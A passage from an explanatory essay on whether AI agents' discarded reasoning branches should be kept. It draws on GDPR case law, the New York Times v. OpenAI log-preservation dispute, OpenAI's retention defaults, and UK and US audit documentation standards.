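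Possible future use is a weak purpose for keeping every branch. A lender has a stronger one if it keeps the reasoning behind refusals so that it can answer complaints of discrimination. A branch about the applicant's age could be the most important evidence in the file, and the legal deadline for complaints would suggest how long to keep it. The same branch would be hard to justify in a log that engineers keep only to measure the agent's speed.

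People also have rights over the guesses stored about them. The EU Court of Justice has held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. The employee who missed her deadlines could therefore ask her employer for a copy of the data it holds about her, including the guess that she was ill. The employer may have to protect other people's information in the same log.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment had worked. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

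The court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that explaining to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough.

A company therefore couldn't satisfy this right by giving a rejected loan applicant the full text of ten branches. But it would need good records to write a true explanation, because the court asked for the procedure the company actually applied.

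Discarded branches may not contain the comparison the court suggested either. To tell an applicant that another €300 a month in income would have changed the result, the lender would normally have to rerun the assessment with the higher income. The lender would have to repeat this many times because the agent's output can vary.

The ruling also requires a company that argues that an explanation would reveal a trade secret to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. A company that had deleted its detailed record would have little to submit. If it has kept the record, a regulator may examine it while the applicant receives a short explanation.

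### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of its programming interface (API). It included conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with an agreement that OpenAI retains none of their data. OpenAI said the order conflicted with its privacy commitments to users.

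OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the two sides agreed to end it, and that OpenAI would keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. In October, OpenAI said that the retained data dated from April to September 2025 and that it would not give this data to the Times or the court "at this time".

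The publishers later received a separate collection of conversations. They had asked for a sample of 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that a keyword search linked to the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision, the National Law Review reports. Wang held that conversations without any of the publishers' text were also relevant because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. An auditor needs an agent's failed attempts for a similar reason, since a collection of only the relevant hits can't show how common those hits are.

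OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. The publishers suing OpenAI say an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Judge Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and described the data as "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, but the publishers complain that it still hid many of their names and web domains, which they needed for their searches. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it removed or masked private information and limited access to the data to protect users.

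ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI litigation, reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over two more collections of conversations, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, after removing identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that the conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

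In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and that some deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They also say that OpenAI had to replace over a million of the sample's 20 million conversations, about 5%, because it had deleted the originals. Such replacements can make a sample less representative, since the conversations people delete may differ from those they keep. OpenAI rejects the allegations, and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that it defended the time and money it had spent producing evidence.

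The publishers also allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of conversations into a form that nobody could search. They dispute several of OpenAI's statements about what it could search. An OpenAI engineer estimated that one engineer, spending a fifth of their time on it, would need three to four weeks to remove identifying details from 20 million conversations. An auditor may find a log almost unusable if nobody can search it or safely share it.

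### What OpenAI deletes by default

OpenAI's 2025 statement also lists its ordinary retention periods, which allow for exceptions on legal and security grounds.

| Service | Default |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it |
| ChatGPT Team | OpenAI removes deleted or unsaved chats within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set the period, and deleted chats go within 30 days |
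| API | Inputs and outputs leave OpenAI's logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never logs inputs or outputs |

The list doesn't mention hidden reasoning separately, and thirty days is much shorter than the six months in the AI Act. A firm that builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's API and sells it to employers is the provider of the high-risk system and can't rely on OpenAI's logs to meet its own duty.

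The firm can save its prompts, the tool results and the answers, but not the full reasoning, which OpenAI withholds. The Act requires the firm to keep logs only if they are under its control, so the discarded branches may be unavailable to everyone when a candidate complains in the fourth month. Zero data retention gives the customer the most privacy from the provider, but it leaves the customer's own copy as the only record.

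### What financial auditors may leave out

Financial auditors have long had to decide which of their working notes to keep. The Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025) is the British edition of the international standard ISA 230. It requires auditors to document enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the work can understand what they did, what evidence they obtained, and what significant judgments they made.

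Paragraph 11 requires auditors to document how they dealt with any information they found that is inconsistent with their final conclusion on a significant matter. But paragraph A4 allows them to leave out superseded drafts, duplicates, earlier copies with typing errors, and notes of "incomplete or preliminary thinking". The standard also states that recording every matter an auditor considered is neither necessary nor practicable.

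Suppose an auditor is checking a company's estimate of how much its customers will fail to pay. One draft gives £20 million because of a typing error. A colleague calculates £5 million, but after a discussion the team accepts the company's figure of £2 million. The auditor can throw away the draft with the typing error, but has to document how the team dealt with the colleague's £5 million.

American rules are stricter about contradictory material. The PCAOB oversees company auditors in the US, and its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, requires the file to include information that contradicts the final conclusions on significant matters. It also requires records of how the team resolved differences in professional judgment. It has no list of drafts that an auditor may discard. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026.

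That exemption appears in *Retention of Records Relevant to Audits and Reviews*, in which the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains its 2003 rule. Drafts and preliminary notes generally fall outside the rule, provided they contain nothing inconsistent with the final conclusion on a significant matter. A rough draft containing the colleague's £5 million figure would therefore have to be kept.

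The SEC first proposed that auditors keep anything that might "cast doubt" on their conclusions. An association of state accountancy boards backed this because government lawyers often complained of receiving only the documents that supported the final report. Accounting firms objected that the phrase could cover every typing error and passing remark, and one commenter feared it would discourage auditors from asking legitimate questions. The SEC dropped the phrase and limited the rule to significant matters. It also said that a change in a preliminary view does not count as a difference in professional judgment if the auditor knew the earlier view rested on incomplete information.

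### Whether the same distinction works for an agent

Some discarded branches fit the accounting categories well and others don't.

| Discarded branch | Closest item in financial auditing | Does the accounting rule work? |
|---|---|---|
| The same idea in different words | A duplicate | Yes, if the record still counts the attempt |
| Three ways of grouping patients that show no benefit from a drug | Contradictory information | Yes, the record should keep them |
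| A branch the controller dropped half finished | Preliminary thinking | Not reliably, because it may have led to the right answer |
| A branch that opened someone's calendar | An entry in the company's accounts | No, because it records an action |

The drug example is the clearest match. The three failed groupings bear directly on the reported conclusion, so deleting them as "preliminary" would defeat the rule's purpose.

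Unlike an accountant's extra drafts, an agent's extra attempts make a conclusion more likely to be a lucky accident, so the record has to count them even if the company deletes their text.

The exemption for preliminary thinking also depends on someone being able to recognise it. An accountant who discards a draft has read it, understands the subject and is accountable for the decision. In a tree search, the controller may drop a good branch because of a faulty score, as it did in most of the failed searches that Yu, Li and Wang studied. Such a branch would look like preliminary thinking, although it is the best evidence of what went wrong.

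Under the SEC's approach, someone has to check each draft for contradictory information before discarding it. An accountant can do that from memory, but no person will have read ten branches of 30,000 tokens each. A company would probably give the job to another language model, but even the best auditing method in Liang and colleagues' tests often missed the faulty step. Sorting the branches could therefore cost more than storing them and still lose important ones.

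Accounting standards treat an auditor's notes separately from the audited company's accounts, but an agent's log combines notes with a record of events. For example, a log might contain the agent's guess about a person, "Maybe she is ill", and an entry showing that it opened her calendar. Opening the calendar affected her, whatever the agent concluded. A company that deletes the guess to protect her privacy can still record which file the agent opened, when, and under whose authority, without copying her appointments into the log.

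Some branches contain sensitive data that contradicts the agent's conclusion. Suppose the agent had found strong evidence that the employee was ill but still reported the expired licence as the reason. The accounting rule would then favour keeping her health information, because it contradicts the conclusion on a significant matter. The GDPR would still require a lawful basis for keeping it, and special protection as health data. The company could restrict access to that branch and delete it once the period for complaints had passed.

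Financial auditors also have a deadline for sorting their papers into a final file, which is 60 days after the audit report in the UK and 14 days after the report's release under the US standard, AS 1215. After that they may not delete anything until the retention period ends (seven years in the US). A company could similarly allow a short period for removing duplicates and redacting personal details, and then lock the log. But someone could also use that period to remove an embarrassing line of reasoning, so the team that built the agent shouldn't be the only one deciding what to delete.
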